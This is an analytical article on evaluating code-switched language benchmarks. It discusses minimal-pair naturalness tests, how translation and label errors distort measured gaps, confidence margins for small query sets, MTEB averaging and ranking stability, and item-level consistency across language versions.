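Researchers who generate code-switched text often ask people to rate how natural it is, as Zeng and colleagues did for CS-MTEB. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) argue that such ratings are unreliable because people use the scale differently and have no alternative sentence for comparison. Sterner and Teufel instead had people choose between two nearly identical sentences.

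One sentence in each pair is something a bilingual person really wrote or said, such as "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei". Its German part means "sing a bit more quietly or I'll call the police". The other sentence moves the switch slightly, replacing "etwas" with "a little". The researchers made the pairs as follows:

1. Label the language of each word and find a point where the language changes.
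2. Machine-translate the sentence into each of its two languages.
3. Match the words of the original with those of the translations.
4. Replace a word next to the switch with its translation, keeping the number of switches the same.

This produced up to 1,000 pairs for each of 11 language combinations. Nine come from Twitter and combine English with another language, and the other two, Turkish–German and Chinese–English, come from transcribed speech.

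Bilingual participants had to pick the original, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. They were right at least 75% of the time in every language combination, with a high of 88% in Turkish–German. Each combination had only one participant, except German–English, which had five.

Some participants may have spotted a bad translation rather than an unnatural switch. Sterner and Teufel checked 100 German–English pairs and found 84 with a real, understandable mixed sentence. In about a quarter of those 84, a processing error could give away the altered version. But even if participants always spotted the altered sentence in that quarter, an overall accuracy of about 80% would mean they were right on about 73% of the rest.

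On German–English, the language model Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters assigned the original sentence a higher probability than the other sentence in 74.8% of pairs, and four smaller Llama 3 models did so in 62.9% to 73.2%. Larger models generally did better in the other language combinations too, except Chinese–English, where size made no difference. Even the largest model did significantly worse than people on German–English.

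These results call for caution with generated tests, because bilingual readers often notice when a single word has been moved. But the results don't cover the most common kind of constructed switch, replacing nouns, because Sterner and Teufel never moved a switch next to a noun. Mohamed and colleagues replaced nouns in their main experiments. They also found that replacing words at random lowered accuracy slightly less than replacing nouns did, so unnatural text isn't necessarily harder for a model to use.

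### Errors that widen or narrow a gap

Mistakes in the rewritten text can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model classifies 90% of texts correctly whether or not they are mixed. In the sarcasm and sentiment data of Majumder and Sen, annotators judged 15% of the sampled translations unsatisfactory. If that share of the mixed texts no longer had a recoverable answer, the model could only guess between two labels on them:

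0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84

The test would report a six-point loss from code-switching, all of it due to the rewriting.

Wrong labels in both versions have the opposite effect. With two equally common labels and a share e of them wrong, a true accuracy a becomes

measured accuracy = a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 80% are measured as 82% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. Label errors in only the mixed version would widen the gap instead. Such errors can occur when researchers copy the label of an English text to a mixed version whose meaning has changed.

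A language model that writes the test can also make it too easy by leaving the hardest words in English, or by using language switches that similar models handle easily. Filtering questions with an embedding model, as Yang and Chai did, carries a similar risk.

### The margin of error with 50 queries

Even perfect rewriting leaves the question of how much the result depends on which queries the researchers happened to choose. For queries that exist in both versions, the calculation uses the difference between the two scores of each query. Suppose a test has 50 queries and these differences have a standard deviation of 30 points:

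standard error = 30 / √50 = 4.2

95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × 4.2, or about ± 8 points

An average loss of five points would therefore be compatible with anything from a loss of 13 to a gain of three. Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost almost exactly that much on the 50 TREC-COVID queries in CSR-L. Its differences may vary less than this, since most of its scores are high, but the published averages don't settle that. The same assumption gives these margins for other tests:

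| Queries | Example | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | FIRE 2025 | ± 10.7 |
| 50 | TREC-COVID in CSR-L | ± 8.3 |
| 151 | One language in MiLQ | ± 4.8 |
| 1,484 | Averaged vectors on mMARCO | ± 1.5 |

At FIRE 2025, the first and second teams were 2.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. Even if the standard deviation were only 15, the margin of error would be over five points, so the order of the top teams is uncertain.

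Using the same queries in both conditions reduces the margin of error considerably. If scores within each condition also have a standard deviation of 30, and the two scores of a query have a correlation of 0.5, the differences have a standard deviation of 30. The margin is then 8.3 points with 50 shared queries, compared with 11.8 points with 50 different queries in each condition. This is another reason to distrust comparisons between a monolingual dataset and an unrelated code-switched one.

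Good search tests are small because people have to judge the documents. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes English searches of Chinese, Persian and Russian news. The assessors developed 92 topics, and 52 to 68 of them remained in each news task. A topic needed about 600 to 700 judgements in one language and about 2,000 across all three.

Testing more models doesn't increase the number of queries. If five of the 50 queries lost their meaning when rewritten, twenty models could all score lower on the mixed-language version for that reason. Using the same language model to rewrite more queries would narrow the margin of error, but it wouldn't remove any systematic fault in that model's writing.

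### What a benchmark average leaves out

*MMTEB* assembled more than 500 embedding tasks and selected 132 of them for its main multilingual benchmark, MTEB(Multilingual). Thirteen of the 132 consist of finding translations, so they always involve two languages. Some of the others are at least partly cross-lingual. One compares English sentences with sentences in Indian languages. Belebele exists in 122 language variants, but its size corresponds to 376 combinations of query and document language, so most of the combinations must pair different languages.

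None of the 132 tasks in MTEB(Multilingual) is listed as code-switched, although the Filipino shopping reviews and African tweets may contain some mixed text. MTEB(Indic), the separate benchmark for Indian languages, has 23 tasks, including one that uses Hindi–English text and another that uses romanised Urdu. If a model lost 30 points on the Hindi–English task, its MTEB(Indic) average would fall by only 1.3 points and its MTEB(Multilingual) average wouldn't change.

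Cross-lingual weaknesses can also disappear in the average. These are scores from MTEB(Indic):

| Model | Rank | Average | Finding translations | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM-7B | 5 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 79.5 |
| LaBSE | 7 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 8 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 57.9 |

LaBSE and MPNet rank next to each other, and their average scores differ by only 3.4 points, but their scores for finding translations differ by 30. GritLM ranks above LaBSE even though its average score is lower, because the ranking uses the Borda count, which gives a model points on each task for every model it outscores. LaBSE would be the better choice for matching translations, and GritLM for searching documents in one language.

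### When rankings are stable

The ranking method can change which model comes first, even when every score is correct. Suppose one model scores 90, 50 and 50 on three datasets and another scores 60 on all three. The first has the higher average, but the second scores higher on two of the three datasets.

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the MTEB leaderboard, using scores from December 2025. They grouped datasets on which models' scores had a correlation above 0.9, since such datasets add little new information. They then drew one dataset at random from each group, three times over, and ranked the models again with 15 methods. The agreement with the leaderboard varied widely by task:

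| Task | Correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Classification | 0.93–0.97 |
| Finding translations | 0.85–0.98 |
| Retrieval | 0.50–0.92 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.50–0.97 |
| Clustering (English) | 0.45–0.72 |

Of the models compared, only llama-embed-nemotron-8b was among the most consistent across tasks in all five languages studied in detail (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish). The comparison covered only open models that had not been trained on the benchmark's own datasets, so it may leave out the best model for a given purpose.

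Most languages have too few datasets to test stability. Of the 1,037 languages on the leaderboard, 798 have a single dataset, usually for finding translations. German, Hindi and Spanish each have only one clustering dataset, so there is no other to substitute.

A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on other tasks. BGE-M3 ranked as the most reliable model for finding translations in all five languages, but in the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues, it often missed Arabic laws that answered English questions when the collection also contained English laws. Changing the ranking method or the selection of translation datasets can't reveal this failure, because finding a translation doesn't require a model to rank documents in two languages against each other.

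### Equal accuracy and different answers

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a system treats the same request in the same way when its language changes. That property is item-level consistency. For a classifier, it is the share of requests that get the same label in every language form. Here are two invented systems that each answer 100 questions in English and in a mixed version:

| | System A | System B |
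|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 70 | 40 |
| Right only in English | 0 | 30 |
| Right only in the mixed version | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong in both versions | 30 | 0 |
| Accuracy in English | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on mixed questions | 70% | 70% |
| Questions with the same outcome | 100% | 40% |

Both systems have a performance gap of zero, but switching the language changes whether System B is right on 60 of the 100 questions. Two colleagues who asked it the same question in different languages would often get different answers.

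The two accuracies, a and b, only set limits on the share of questions that a system gets right both times. That share must lie between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. If both accuracies are 70%, it can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If both are 95%, it must be at least 90%, so the problem matters most for systems of moderate accuracy.

A performance gap is therefore the minimum share of questions whose outcome changes, and the actual share can be much larger. Likewise, in the 50-query example, if the differences were normally distributed with a mean of −5 points and a standard deviation of 30, about 43% of queries would score higher in their mixed version, and about a third would change by more than 30 points.

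In the study by Ki and colleagues, when an English and a non-English article disagreed about a fact, models gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often if the question was in that article's language. The articles stayed the same, so the answer must have differed between the two question languages on at least 55.7% of the questions on average. The questions were deliberately hard to answer consistently, and none of them mixed languages.

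Mohamed and colleagues already have matching English and mixed-language versions of thousands of questions, so comparing a model's answers pair by pair would give the corresponding figure for code-switching. Some models give varying answers to the same question, so asking each English question twice would show how much of the inconsistency is unrelated to language.

Consistency alone is not enough, since a classifier that labels everything "positive" is perfectly consistent. Measuring the share of requests that a system gets right in every form avoids this problem. In search, the equivalent check compares the lists of results, because an English query and its mixed version can both score 60 on nDCG@10 without sharing any documents.
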